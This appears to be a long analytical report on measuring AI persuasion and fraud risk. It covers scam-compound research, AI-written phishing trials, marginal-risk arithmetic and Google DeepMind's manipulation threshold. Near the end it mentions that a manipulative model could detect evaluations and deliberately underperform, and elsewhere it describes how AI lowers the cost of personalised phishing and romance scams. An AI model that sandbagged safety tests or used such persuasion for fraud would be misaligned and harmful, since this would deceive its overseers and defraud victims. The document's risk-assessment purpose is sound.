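| Recruit enough people | Aimed for about 1,000 conversations per group, without a power calculation | Partly |
| Report comparable results with uncertainty | Used the same scale and gave confidence intervals | Yes |
| Disclose differences between the tests | Reported that people couldn't paste text or type while waiting for a reply | Yes |
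| Report time, resources and incentives | Gave pay, bonuses, preparation and reply times | Yes |
| Match real conditions | Used text conversations between strangers, with every human message typed from scratch | Partly |

The sample size is a bigger problem for the canvassers than for the other groups, because there were only 19 of them, all from one firm. About 1,000 conversations give a precise estimate of how persuasive these 19 were, but another firm's staff might be better or worse.

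The ban on pasting kept AI-written text out of the human messages, which the comparison required. But a professional campaigner would normally have prepared answers ready to paste, so the ban may have lowered the human baseline and exaggerated the AI's lead. The AI also started with a prompt based on earlier research into what persuades people. The debaters saw that prompt only during the coaching, so their coached result is the fairest comparison in the study.

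The researchers published their data and code, so outsiders can check the statistics, but they released only 24 of the conversations. They withheld the rest partly because someone could use them to train more persuasive models. STREAM allows developers to leave out sensitive details if an independent third party, such as a government AI institute, has seen them and vouches for the report. The UK's AI Security Institute funded this study and employs several of the researchers, so a different third party would have to review the withheld conversations.

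Even a human baseline that met every criterion would apply to only some threats. These persuaders argued for policies and raised money for a real charity, so their results don't show how an AI would compare with a professional fraudster.

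## Comparing AI with human fraudsters

For fraud, the right baseline is whatever the criminal already uses. Without AI, a gang that sends phishing emails to thousands of people would reuse an old template, and a gang that runs romance scams would have another worker message the victims.

Fraud also happens in stages, and different people often handle different stages. An AI system could be better than the usual worker at making contact but worse at taking the money, so a single success rate for "AI fraud" would hide the difference.

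### Who does the work in a scam compound

For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 145 insiders from scam compounds in Southeast Asia and 5 victims. Of the insiders, 115 were low-level scammers, most of them trafficked, and 30 held higher positions, such as team leader, money launderer or AI specialist. The gangs ran "romance-baiting" scams, the researchers' preferred term for pig butchering.

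The researchers divide the scam into three stages. In the "hook", workers send opening messages in bulk and drop people who seem unpromising. In the "line", they befriend the rest over weeks or months. In the "sinker", senior staff take over the conversation and get the victim to invest in a fake platform.

In one division in Myanmar with about 300 staff, 87% worked on the first two stages. The other 13% took the money, managed the operation, laundered the proceeds and ran the technology. The paper's abstract applies the 87% figure to scam labour in general, although it comes from this one division. There is better evidence for the handover between stages, which 127 of the 145 insiders described.

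Much of the work in the first two stages is scripted. One trafficked worker said the gang supplied dialogues to copy and paste, and training in how to manipulate people. The human baseline for these stages is therefore someone following a script under threat of punishment, who is much less skilled than an expert persuader.

These workers already use AI. From late 2024, the researchers asked 34 insiders about it, and all of them said they used ChatGPT in their daily work, mainly to translate messages, polish their tone and draft replies. Three former forced labourers gave similar accounts in Reuters' *We set out to craft a phishing scam* (2025). The 34 insiders aren't a random sample, because the researchers found people through aid organisations, survivor networks and field contacts. But if their use of ChatGPT is typical, a worker without AI is an outdated baseline, and testers should compare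 a fully automated scammer with a worker who uses ChatGPT.

None of the insiders described a gang that had automated the whole befriending stage. They said trafficked labour was still cheaper than access to AI models.

### A week of messages from a person and an AI

Gressel and colleagues also tested whether an AI could do the befriending. They asked volunteers to text two partners for seven days, for at least 15 minutes a day with each. The volunteers believed both partners were people, but one was an AI agent running mainly on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Both partners followed the same general plan for building trust, and all the conversations stayed platonic. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app.

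The main study began with 32 people, but 10 dropped out. The remaining 22 trusted the AI more than the human on an overall score that combined three questionnaires (P = 0.007). The clearest differences were in emotional trust and the feeling of connection. The AI's lead on reliability and on a scale for trust in online settings was small enough to be due to chance.

The AI got 46% of the 22 volunteers (about 10) to install its app, and the human partners got 18% (about 4). The researchers call the difference significant but give no P value. If the AI and the human partners were equally persuasive, a gap this large would still arise by chance between about 3% and 18% of the time, depending on how many volunteers installed both apps. The evidence on compliance is therefore weaker than the evidence on trust.

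The partners also recommended different apps. The human suggested a puzzle game and the AI suggested a productivity tool, so some volunteers may simply have found the AI's app more useful. Swapping the apps for half of the volunteers would have removed this problem.

The human partners were university recruits with six hours of training. Gressel and colleagues acknowledge that their human baseline is probably too low because real scammers have months of practice and a desperate motive. The mismatch is worst for the final request, because in the compounds the gang's most skilled staff ask for the money.

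Volunteers sent 70% to 80% of their messages to the AI, which may explain much of the extra trust. One called it "a very good listener". A person who wrote as often and as attentively might have earned the same trust, but workers in the compounds handle dozens of conversations at once and can't give everyone that much attention. To separate skill from attention, researchers would need human partners who send as many messages as the AI does.

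After the trial, the researchers revealed that one partner had been an AI, and 20 of the 22 volunteers correctly identified it. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight, because the volunteers had trusted the AI at the time and those who had doubts had mostly dismissed them. That is plausible, but guessing would have produced only about 11 correct answers, so there must have been real differences to notice. A warning beforehand might have changed the result.

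### Why installing an app isn't losing money

The researchers couldn't ethically take people's money, so they asked them to install an app instead. The request resembles one step of the real scam, in which victims sign up to a fraudulent investment platform. But the app is free and easy to delete. Someone might install it out of politeness to a person they have chatted with all week, but they are unlikely to hand over their retirement savings for the same reason. Gressel and colleagues say that the 46% figure doesn't predict how many people would lose money.

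Using a harmless request as a stand-in could also distort the comparison between the AI and human partners. Suppose the AI is better at being pleasant and an experienced scammer is better at overcoming fear of loss. A harmless request would show the AI's advantage but not the scammer's, because there is no fear to overcome.

The trial also had no comparison group in which a stranger or the researchers simply asked people to install an app, so we can't tell how many of the 10 installations resulted from the week of friendship. And the volunteers had agreed to keep talking for seven days, whereas most targets of a real scam can ignore the first message. The trial therefore didn't test whether an AI can get a target to start talking, and it provides little evidence of how well an AI keeps the attention of someone who is free to leave.

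### Phishing emails from experts and from AI

Phishing is easier to study because sending the email is most of the attack, and researchers can count clicks. In *Devising and Detecting Phishing Emails Using Large Language Models* (2024), emails by OpenAI's GPT-4 drew clicks from 30% to 44% of recipients, compared with 19% to 28% for generic emails and 69% to 79% for emails that people wrote with an expert method.

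Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, then reported that AI had caught up. They randomly assigned 101 people, mostly students and others connected with universities, to receive one of four kinds of email. The counts in this table are calculated from the published percentages.

| Email | People who clicked | Share |
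|---|---|---|
| Generic spam, lightly edited | 3 of 26 | 12% |
| Written by human experts | 13 of 24 | 54% |
| Written by AI (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 14 of 26 | 54% |
| Written by AI with human help | 14 of 25 | 56% |

The AI emails clearly beat the generic spam. Their tie with the human experts' emails is much less certain, because the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −28 to +27 percentage points. The AI emails could have been far better or far worse than the experts', and a study of this size would probably not have detected the difference.

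The human and AI emails also differed in how personalized they were. The experts wrote one email for their whole group of recipients, about research positions open to students in any subject, while the AI looked up each person and wrote to them individually. This is a fair test if a criminal would otherwise send a good template to a small group, but it doesn't show that AI writes as well as an expert who has researched the same target.

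The journal version of the study, *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026), also discloses that a formatting fault affected the link in 11 of the 24 expert emails. Of the people who received those emails, 72% clicked. That is presumably 8 people, which would mean that 5 of the other 13 (38%) clicked. The expert emails without the fault may therefore have done worse than the AI's, though 13 people are too few to be sure.

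### A larger test with better baselines

*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam et al., 2026) compared AI-written and human-written phishing emails on 7,741 employees of a German university, as part of its regular security training. The study included all the arms this comparison requires: a human-written template, a generic AI email, personalised AI emails, and personalised emails by a researcher with expertise in phishing. The researcher used the same kind of public information as the AI and spent seven minutes on each of 100 targets.

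The paper's main finding is that personalised AI emails had almost three times the click rate of generic ones. *AI Goes Phishing*, a summary from the researchers' institute, BIFOLD, rounds this up to three times. But the researchers could personalise emails only for employees with public information online. Most of the generic emails went to employees without any, who clicked on generic emails less often than employees with public information did. However, Czybik and colleagues also sent each generic email to about 300 people who did have public information, which allows a comparison between similar people.

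| Email | Clicks, all recipients | Clicks, recipients with public information |
|---|---|---|
| Human expert, personalised | 24.2% | 24.2% |
| AI, personalised | 10.4% | 10.4% |
| AI, generic | 3.7% | about 7% |
| Human template, generic | 4.1% | about 5% |

(The paper gives 10.0% for the personalised AI emails because it divides by emails sent. The table divides by emails delivered, as the paper does for the other three.)

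Among similar people, personalised AI emails got about twice as many clicks as the human template and one and a half times as many as the generic AI email. That gain is real, but a good part of the "almost triples" figure came from comparing different people. Personalisation also made little difference among the employees with the most public information, of whom 6.3% clicked on personalised AI emails and 5% to 6% on generic ones.

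The human expert outperformed the AI by 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 5 to 22). The AI systems were very different from those Heiding and colleagues tested, which may explain why the two results seem to conflict. Czybik and colleagues used small models that ran on a single graphics processor, partly to protect employees' privacy. In a small trial, ChatGPT produced better profiles of the targets. Their result shows that small local models did worse than one expert, but not whether a frontier model would too.

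Other field studies have compared generic emails. Czybik and colleagues report that *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024), a university study with 9,129 participants, found that AI emails could match human ones. Two 2026 studies, *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* and *Engineered Persuasion*, measured how suspicious or convincing people found AI-written emails. Such ratings can help explain why an email works, but people who know they are judging emails may be warier than people going through their inbox.

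### The Reuters test on older people

In 2025, Reuters reporters and Fred Heiding tested AI-written phishing emails on 108 older volunteers in California, and about 11% clicked on a link. The reporters had used chatbots to write several dozen emails and picked the nine that seemed most likely to work. The test included no human-written email or standard template for comparison.

The test shows that chatbots can write phishing emails that get some older people to click, even people who had agreed to take part in a study about emails. One who clicked was an 85-year-old retired physician who had nearly lost money in a real scam not long before.

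The Reuters test can't show that AI made the emails more effective, because an old template might have worked just as well on these volunteers. Reuters acknowledges that its reporters' choice of emails also contributed to the result, so a fair comparison would have needed templates chosen with the same care.

Reuters compares the 11% with a figure from the security company Proofpoint, whose clients sent millions of test emails to their own employees and fooled the recipient 5.8% of the time. The AI emails look about twice as effective only because the 11% is the share of volunteers who were fooled, while Proofpoint's figure is the share of emails that succeeded. *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (Heiding and Lermen, 2025) reports that the volunteers received up to three emails each. Twelve of the 268 emails succeeded, which is 4.5%, slightly below Proofpoint's rate.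 Even the corrected comparison is weak, because it compares retired volunteers with employees at work, and click rates can vary many times over between email templates.

Adding a template group would have required more volunteers. Researchers need more than 300 people in each group to reliably distinguish a click rate of 11% from one of 5%. Heiding and Lermen acknowledge that their sample was small and that volunteers may have been more cautious than usual because several emails arrived within a few days. If so, the true click rate would be higher, but the rate for a template would be higher too, so the AI's uplift over a template would remain unknown.

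### Higher success or cheaper labour

The evidence differs by stage, and it depends on what the criminal would otherwise have done.

| Stage | Existing method | Does AI succeed more often? | Does AI save labour? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass phishing | Reused template | No clear gain from generic AI emails | Very little, since a template is already cheap |
| Personalised phishing | Template | Yes, about double in one large study | No, it costs slightly more |
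| Personalised phishing | Skilled writer | No, equal or worse so far | Yes, a great deal |
| Befriending a victim | Compound worker | Probably, compared with beginners | Unclear |
| Taking the money | Senior scammer | Not tested | Not tested |

Personalised phishing appears twice because the same AI email raises one criminal's success rate and saves another criminal labour. Heiding and colleagues took about 34 minutes to research and write to one target by hand, while their AI tool did it for about four cents. Czybik and colleagues' system needed about 45 seconds and three cents per email. At those prices, a gang that could never afford to write to thousands of people individually can now do so, and the template is the right baseline for that gang.

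A gain in success would matter most at the befriending stage, because it takes up so much of the workforce. The trial of 22 people makes such a gain plausible, and newer models may do better than the one it used. It is harder to show that AI would lower labour costs. The insiders said that AI cost more than trafficked workers, although Gressel and colleagues expect that to change as prices fall and police raid more compounds. A lone fraudster has no trafficked workers and couldn't keep up dozens of friendships for months without AI, so the baseline for that person is no romance scam at all.

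The only evidence on the last stage is the insiders' testimony. They said that gangs reserve this stage for their best people, because a mistake then could waste weeks of work on a victim.

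## From success rates to marginal risk

The harm a model does depends on its success rate, how many people it reaches, and how much each victim loses, so two models with the same success rate can do very different amounts of harm.

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, measure marginal risk, the harm a model adds, against existing technology, other models or some other reference point. They were writing about models that anyone can download, but their six steps work for any model. Here they are applied to romance fraud:

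1. Identify the threat, including who would misuse the model and with what resources. "Manipulation" is too broad. "A lone fraudster uses a chatbot to befriend lonely people and then asks them for money" is specific enough.
2. Describe the existing risk. Without the model, the fraudster could send stock messages to thousands of people or write to a few by hand.
3. Describe the existing defences. Dating sites remove fake profiles, banks query unusual payments, and friends say "this is a scam".
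4. Look for evidence of added risk. If the model only duplicates what older tools can do, or existing defences would stop it anyway, it adds little. Kapoor and colleagues point out that email filters can catch a phishing email whether a person or an AI wrote it.
5. Ask how easily people could defend against any new risk. A bank that delays large payments to strangers protects its customers whoever did the persuading, whereas labelling messages as AI-generated seems to do little.
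6. State the assumptions and uncertainties, such as how quickly the model will become cheaper to run.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven published analyses of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. They stress that the gaps make these six insufficient to show an added risk, but don't make them wrong. More than two years later, the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reports that most evaluations don't compare models systematically with existing tools. Even a manipulation evaluation with good baselines covers only part of step 4.

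### A formula for added harm

The added harm from a model is the harm with it minus the harm without it:

Added harm = (R₁ × s₁ × L₁) − (R₀ × s₀ × L₀)

- **R** is the number of people reached.
- **s** is the success rate, written as a fraction.
- **L** is the average loss per success.
- The subscript 1 means "with the model" and 0 means "without it".

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) takes a similar approach. It first estimates the risk without language models, using historical rates, case studies and expert advice, and then estimates how much risk the models add.

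An evaluation with a baseline measures s₁ and s₀. If they are equal, the uplift is zero, but the added harm can be large if the model reaches more people or takes more from each one. For example, most of the AI's lead over the fundraising canvassers came from larger gifts, which a test that only counted donors would have missed.

The result should be an absolute number because, as *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) points out, a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

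### Three ways to run the same scam

In this invented example, a fraudster can contact people through a human worker, a crude bot or a frontier model.

| | Human | Crude bot | Frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per attempt | $5 | $0.001 | $0.10 |
| Success rate | 2% | 0.01% | 2% |
| Cost per success | $250 | $10 | $5 |
| Victims from a million attempts | 20,000 | 100 | 20,000 |
| Cost of a million attempts | $5 million | $1,000 | $100,000 |

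The cost per success is the cost per attempt divided by the success rate. For the human, that is $5 ÷ 0.02 = $250.

Any single comparison would mislead:

- The model's success rate is the same as the human's, so it appears to add nothing. But a fraudster with $100,000 to spend would get 400 victims by paying people and 20,000 by using the model.
- The model's success rate is 200 times the bot's, which exaggerates its value to a fraudster who can contact as many people as he likes. He could get half as many victims for the same money with the bot.
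- The model's cost per success is half the bot's, which makes the two look similar. But the bot would have to contact 200 million people to find 20,000 victims, and the fraudster may not have that many addresses.

The added harm also depends on what the fraudster would have done without the model. Suppose he can reach a million people and keeps everything the victims lose. If each victim loses $200, an attempt by a human brings in $4 on average and costs $5, so he wouldn't pay anyone to do it. If each victim loses $1,000, the same attempt brings in $20, and he would hire as many workers as he could find.

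| Loss per victim | Without the model | With the model | Added harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | Bot finds 100 victims, who lose $20,000 | 20,000 victims lose $4 million | $3.98 million |
| $1,000, with plenty of workers | Workers find 20,000 victims, who lose $20 million | 20,000 victims lose $20 million | $0 |
| $1,000, with workers for only 100,000 attempts | Workers and bot find 2,090 victims, who lose $2.09 million | 20,000 victims lose $20 million | $17.91 million |

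The success rates are the same in every row, but the added harm ranges from nothing to almost $18 million. In the middle row, the model's only effect is to save the fraudster $4.9 million in wages, though he might spend the savings on finding more people to contact. As in Herley's model of scam profits, the cost of a conversation determines which victims are worth pursuing.

The example is too simple because it assumes that the model would still succeed with 2% of people after contacting a million of them. In practice, people would warn each other and websites would block the accounts.

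### What it costs to persuade a voter

The best published figures on cost come from politics. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Zhongren Chen and colleagues estimated that persuading one American voter costs $48 to $74 with a chatbot and $100 with ordinary advertising. (Hedrih (2026), in *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?*, gives the chatbot range in the journal version as $48 to $75.)

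The estimates start from survey experiments in which chatbots were about as persuasive as videos. In one, a conversation with a chatbot and a three-minute video of a teacher each raised support for cheaper college tuition for undocumented immigrants by about 13 percentage points. About five points of that increase remained after five weeks, and the researchers used the smaller figure.

They then tried three ways of getting people to talk to a chatbot:

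| Recruitment | Cost per conversation | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|
| Advertisements on Meta | $3.68 | $74 |
| Advertisements on Meta that offered $1 for a conversation | $2.64 | $53 |
| Paid volunteers on Prolific | $2.39 | $48 |

If 5% of conversations persuade a voter, each persuaded voter costs 20 times as much as a conversation. Running the AI model cost only about five cents per conversation. The rest of the money went on getting someone to take part.

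For ordinary advertising, the researchers used a price of $50 per thousand views on YouTube, or five cents a view. Survey participants had to watch the video and were told to pay attention, so the researchers assumed that a real advertisement would have only 1% of the effect, or 0.05 percentage points. The cost is therefore $0.05 ÷ 0.0005 = $100 per persuaded voter.

The result depends largely on the 1% figure, which was the lowest of 12 experts' estimates. Their median was 14% and their highest was 60%. If the researchers' other numbers are kept, the cost of advertising per voter is $1 divided by the share of the effect that survives outside the survey, so the experts' median gives about $7. Advertising would be cheaper than the cheapest chatbot if just over 2% of the effect survived.

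Chen and colleagues assumed that the chatbot would keep its full effect. They had some reason to treat it differently from advertising, since they counted only people who had written to the chatbot, whereas advertisers also pay for viewers who are looking at something else. But they acknowledge that they may have overstated the chatbot's effect, because the survey participants may have been easier to persuade or more willing to engage than most Americans. These figures are therefore weak evidence that AI persuasion is cheaper than advertising.

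The "voters" also changed their minds only about a policy. Earlier field experiments found that campaigns have little or no effect on which candidate people choose in a general election.

More persuasive models would lower the cost, since doubling the effect of a conversation halves the cost per voter persuaded. But they wouldn't solve the problem of recruitment. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement on Meta, only 73 sent the chatbot at least two messages. Prolific had about 110,000 active users in the United States, so talking to all of them would persuade about 5,500.

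A later field experiment, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), had even more trouble recruiting people. Researchers emailed 4.97 million registered voters in three states and offered to pay those who joined, but only 4,423 enrolled, or about one in 1,100. Eight weeks of covert persuasion had little effect on their views, which is another reason to doubt that survey effects carry over in full.

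Recruitment matters much less to a company whose chatbot already has many users. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* notes that hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots each week, and that developers can decide which positions their models argue for. In the formula, such a company starts with a very large R at almost no extra cost, so it could change many minds even with a very small success rate.

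### When the baseline moves

The most serious objection to measuring marginal risk is that it can hide a gradual increase. Suppose a model persuades 10% of people in a test, and each of the next five releases persuades two percentage points more than the one before, so that the last persuades 20%. If the developer's alert threshold (the result that prompts a closer look) is a gain of five points over the previous model, no release reaches it, even though the success rate has doubled.

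Small gains are also easy to miss. With 1,000 people per group, a test has only about a 30% chance of detecting the rise from 10% to 12%, and even less chance of detecting the later increases. If the developer recruits new people for each comparison, there is roughly a one-in-four chance that none of the five shows a significant difference. Comparing the last release with the original model would almost certainly detect the ten-point difference. An equivalence test wouldn't help, because with a five-point margin the developer could correctly report that each release was equivalent to the last.

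Gains of this size do happen, as with the 3.5-point update to GPT-4o that Hackenburg and colleagues tested.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls this problem "risk creep". *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) and *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) call it the "boiling frog". Each company can reasonably judge that its own contribution is small, while nobody tracks the total.

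A blog post called *marginal risk is bs* adds that a developer can make each release add less risk by releasing smaller upgrades more often. Ten releases that each gain one point would look even safer than five that each gain two. The number of developers matters too, since ten companies that each raise the risk by 1% in a month together raise it by about 10%. The post mentions limiting how fast the risk may rise over time as a possible remedy. A yearly limit would remove the advantage of small steps but would still have to cover all developers together.

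### Fixed reference points

The usual remedy is to compare every release with a fixed baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates baselines without modern AI, such as the technology of 2023, from baselines that include the most dangerous models already available. It recommends that developers state which kind they use. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests comparing models with standard tools such as web search. It advises against comparing a new model with every other available model, because some widely available ones already lack adequate safeguards.

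For manipulation, the fixed reference could be a leaflet, a scripted bot or an old model. The material has to stay the same, but testers need to measure its effect again each time because the public changes. Suppose a leaflet persuades 10% of people this year and a frontier model persuades 20%, an uplift of 10 points. Two years later, people are warier, so the same leaflet persuades 6% and a new model persuades 16%. If testers compare the new model with the old leaflet result, its uplift is 6 points and it looks less persuasive than its predecessor. If they test the leaflet again on the new participants, the uplift is still 10 points.

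Evaluators should also report the raw success rates. In this example, each attempt now persuades fewer people than before, but the uplift alone wouldn't show that because it stays at 10 points.

Keeping the material the same isn't always possible either. A leaflet about a policy debate goes out of date. Companies regularly retire their closed models, and Kapoor and colleagues complain that this makes it hard to repeat research that used them. A script or a downloadable model is easier to preserve, but human persuaders can't be held constant, and many now use AI in their work.

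The Frontier Model Forum has a different worry, that developers who judge acceptable risk by a fixed historical standard could fall behind less careful competitors, and that some threats change for reasons unrelated to AI. Developers therefore have reason to be careful about what they promise to do after a bad result, but they can still measure against a fixed reference.

Developers need both comparisons for different decisions. If the previous model is already available to everyone, withholding the new one prevents only the latest two-point gain. The ten-point total shows whether banks, websites and governments need better defences against AI persuasion in general.

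### Whether existing harm excuses an equal new one

Even with good measurements, people disagree about what a low marginal risk justifies. Suppose a fraud gang can already download a model as persuasive as the one a company wants to release. Withholding the new model wouldn't protect anyone from the gang, and it would deny everyone else the benefits. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* applies this reasoning to downloadable models and treats the added risk as minimal if the same capabilities are already cheap and easy to get elsewhere.

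Williams and colleagues reply that this is true only if criminals know about the other model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using the two together. The argument is weaker still when a chatbot harms its own users, for example by giving bad health advice, because a second harmful chatbot increases the number of people exposed.

Marginal risk also faces a moral objection. *marginal risk is bs* describes a hypothetical laboratory so careless that each month it has a 1% chance of starting a pandemic. This would be unacceptable even if another laboratory were just as careless. Williams and colleagues similarly doubt that an airline could persuade a regulator to relax its safety rules by pointing out that a competitor had killed more passengers.

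Their most difficult case concerns a worker employed at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each company could argue that the worker would have become ill even without exposure at its mine. The formula puts each company's added harm at zero, even though the worker dies. Courts in some countries would hold every company liable. The formula can estimate what would change if one company acted differently, but it can't determine who is responsible.

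A commenter on the blog post defends the arithmetic of marginal risk with an extreme hypothetical. Three developers each have an 80% chance of building an AI system capable of killing everyone, and the first such system built has only a 10% chance of being safe. The chance of catastrophe is 89.3% with three developers and 86.4% with two, so the third developer adds only 2.9 percentage points. The commenter calls the situation terrible and notes that the calculation ignores possible cooperation.

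Much of the disagreement is about that last point. The formula treats the world without the model as fixed, but one company's decision can change what others do. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns that if companies take their competitors' expected risks into account, each may behave recklessly because it expects the others to. If restraint by one company makes restraint by others more likely, the marginal risk of a release is higher than a comparison with today's models would indicate. Nobody has measured the size of this effect, so the argument from existing harm is safest for a small developer whose decision few others would notice.

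### Persuaders far better than any human

A separate dispute is whether today's baselines reveal anything about much more capable systems. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) compares superhuman persuasion to an intelligent adult getting a child to act against their own interests. The child may not understand what the adult is trying to do, which gives the adult more than a slight advantage over another child attempting the same thing. The paper adds that where power is concentrated, an AI might need to persuade only one person, such as a dictator. The average result from a thousand paid volunteers wouldn't reveal much about that danger.

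Some current evidence fits the analogy. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, whether people thought their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were false (a correlation of 0.05). Some people are persuaded by a charming salesman and others by a stern expert, so an AI system that could play whichever part suited each listener might outdo every individual human without needing a new kind of persuasion.

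Sceptics argue that AI persuasion will stay within human limits. Hackenburg and colleagues note that, according to influential theories of communication, there are hard psychological limits on how far people can be persuaded. In the forum discussion *slightly super persuasion will do*, one contributor suggests that evolution refined human persuasion in a way it never refined mathematical ability, because persuading others helped people to have children. The contributor therefore expects AI to surpass people in mathematics long before it does in persuasion, but admits that current models' abilities cast doubt on this.

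The evolutionary argument is the weaker of the two. Humans evolved among people who could speak only so fast, and current models seem to win by making far more claims. But the AI lost its lead over coached debaters when it was limited to human speed and message length, which favours the sceptics in another way. It suggests that today's models persuade by doing more of what people already do, rather than by a new method.

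Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, adds that he can find no evidence of superhuman persuasion outside studies, although any campaign or intelligence agency could now use it. Simon also thinks turning persuasive ability into real influence may be hard. This is some evidence that current models have limited practical effect, but a successful covert operation might leave few traces, and later models may face different obstacles.

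Today's baselines could show whether models have started to persuade in a way that people can't, although they can't show how persuasive AI will eventually become. One sign would be that a model clearly outperforms skilled humans when both write at the same speed and send messages of the same length. Another would be that a model succeeds with requests that almost everyone refuses when a person makes them. Researchers could run both tests on each new model, using harmless requests.

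Even these tests would work only if the model performed as well as it could. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, frontier models can increasingly distinguish tests from real use. A model that could manipulate its overseers might also detect the test and deliberately underperform, in which case it would score no better than the debaters.

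## How developers and regulators use baselines

After measuring a model's uplift, a developer still has to decide how much is too much. Google DeepMind has defined a danger level for manipulation and compares its models with flashcards. OpenAI had such a level until April 2025, when it removed persuasion from its framework for severe risks. The EU treats harmful manipulation as one of the main risks of the most capable models, but lets developers choose the baseline.

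### Google DeepMind's danger level

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is built around "critical capability levels", at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind (2025) introduced one for manipulation in September 2025 and kept it in version 3.1 of the framework, published in April 2026. A model reaches this level if it meets three conditions:

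- It can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" over the course of its interactions with people.
- It can do this in high-stakes contexts that the company has identified.
- The result would reasonably be additional expected harm on a severe scale.

A footnote defines "additional" as relative to a world without generative AI. Because that reference point is fixed, a large total increase is still visible when it builds up through small upgrades.

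The company calls the manipulation level exploratory and says it may change substantially. Version 3.1 also added lower "tracked" levels for harm that is significant but not severe. These cover weapons and the loss of human control over AI, but not manipulation. A model that made romance scams somewhat more profitable could therefore do significant harm without reaching any level in the framework.

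Google DeepMind doesn't test every model continuously, so it also sets an alert threshold below each critical level. If a model stays under the threshold, the company assumes no model it develops before the next round of testing will reach the critical level. If a model crosses the threshold, staff and outside experts assess how close it is to the critical level and prepare a response. They can raise the threshold if they decide the model is still far from dangerous.

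To decide whether an updated model needs a full new assessment, Google DeepMind first checks whether the update has brought meaningful new capabilities, using information such as the model's size and its scores on general benchmarks. In August 2026, it applied this rule to three audio models for translation and transcription, which it judged against its assessments of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.7 Flash (Google DeepMind, 2026). That seems reasonable for a transcription tool, but a chatbot can become more persuasive without growing larger, as GPT-4o did, and perhaps without doing better on general benchmarks. The company may also run lighter versions of its danger tests at this stage, and it probably should do so for manipulation.

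### Two baselines and two answers

The first published result under the new level was for Gemini 3 Pro. Google DeepMind recruited 610 people in the UK through Prolific for its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). Some talked to a chatbot that had instructions to win them over to a position and a list of manipulative tactics it could use. Others read flashcards with common arguments for or against a position. The researchers measured changes in opinion and whether people would donate to a cause or sign a petition.

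| Gemini 3 Pro compared with | Result |
|---|---|
| Flashcards | Significantly more effective on most measures |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, the earlier model | No significant difference |

The two results are compatible, because Gemini 2.5 Pro also beat the flashcards. Someone who read only the first result might think Gemini 3 Pro had brought a new danger, while the second alone might suggest that it had little manipulative ability. The flashcard comparison is the relevant one for the critical level, because the company defines that level relative to a world without generative AI. The comparison with Gemini 2.5 Pro helps show what the new release changes.

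However, the second comparison was weak. Kowal and colleagues had already pointed out its wide error bars, and the sample size explains them. The company reports 421 chatbot users and 189 flashcard readers "for each model", but those numbers add up to all 610 participants, so it is unclear how many people talked to each model. If the 421 were split evenly, each model had about 210. With success rates near 50%, a test of that size can reliably detect only differences of about 14 percentage points or more. Even with 421 people per model, the threshold would be about 10 points.

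Gemini 3 Pro also used manipulative tactics more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, both when instructed to manipulate and when instructed only to help a simulated user reach a decision. Google DeepMind found no evidence that this made the model more effective. This is consistent with its later, larger study, in which heavier use of manipulative tactics barely changed outcomes. However, the safety test was too small to settle the question.

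### What an undisclosed threshold hides

Google DeepMind concluded that Gemini 3 Pro's results "did not near alert thresholds", but the safety report doesn't state the thresholds for manipulation. Outsiders can check that the chatbot beat the flashcards but not whether the margin was acceptable.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) provides one more number. The largest odds ratio for belief change, compared with a non-AI baseline, was 3.6 for both Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, and this was below the alert threshold. If the threshold is an odds ratio, it must therefore be higher than 3.6. How alarming that is depends on how well the baseline works:

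| Success rate with the baseline | Success rate at an odds ratio of 3.6 | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 6.8% | 4.8 points |
| 20% | 47.4% | 27.4 points |
| 50% | 78.3% | 28.3 points |

A threshold based on an odds ratio would also depend on the test's subject. In Akbulut and colleagues' study, a threshold of 4 would have raised an alert for finance but not for health or policy, largely because the finance flashcards were so unpersuasive. A company could keep a model below such a threshold by writing more persuasive flashcards.

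If a report gives only the largest odds ratio, two models can look equally persuasive even if one has become more persuasive on every other measure. The largest of several uncertain estimates also tends to be too high, because it is often the one that chance has pushed up the most.

The critical level depends on harm, which an odds ratio alone can't measure. Google DeepMind describes its updated method as assessing additional expected harm more directly, but for manipulation it published no estimate of how many people someone misusing a model could reach or how much each victim would lose.

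The same safety report uses human baselines for other dangers. Outside testers compared how quickly Gemini 3 Pro and people completed some cybersecurity tasks, and the company scored the model's AI research against human solutions. For weapons, experts compared the model's help with what someone could find on the web. The manipulation test has no human persuaders, although they would be easier to recruit than cybersecurity professionals.

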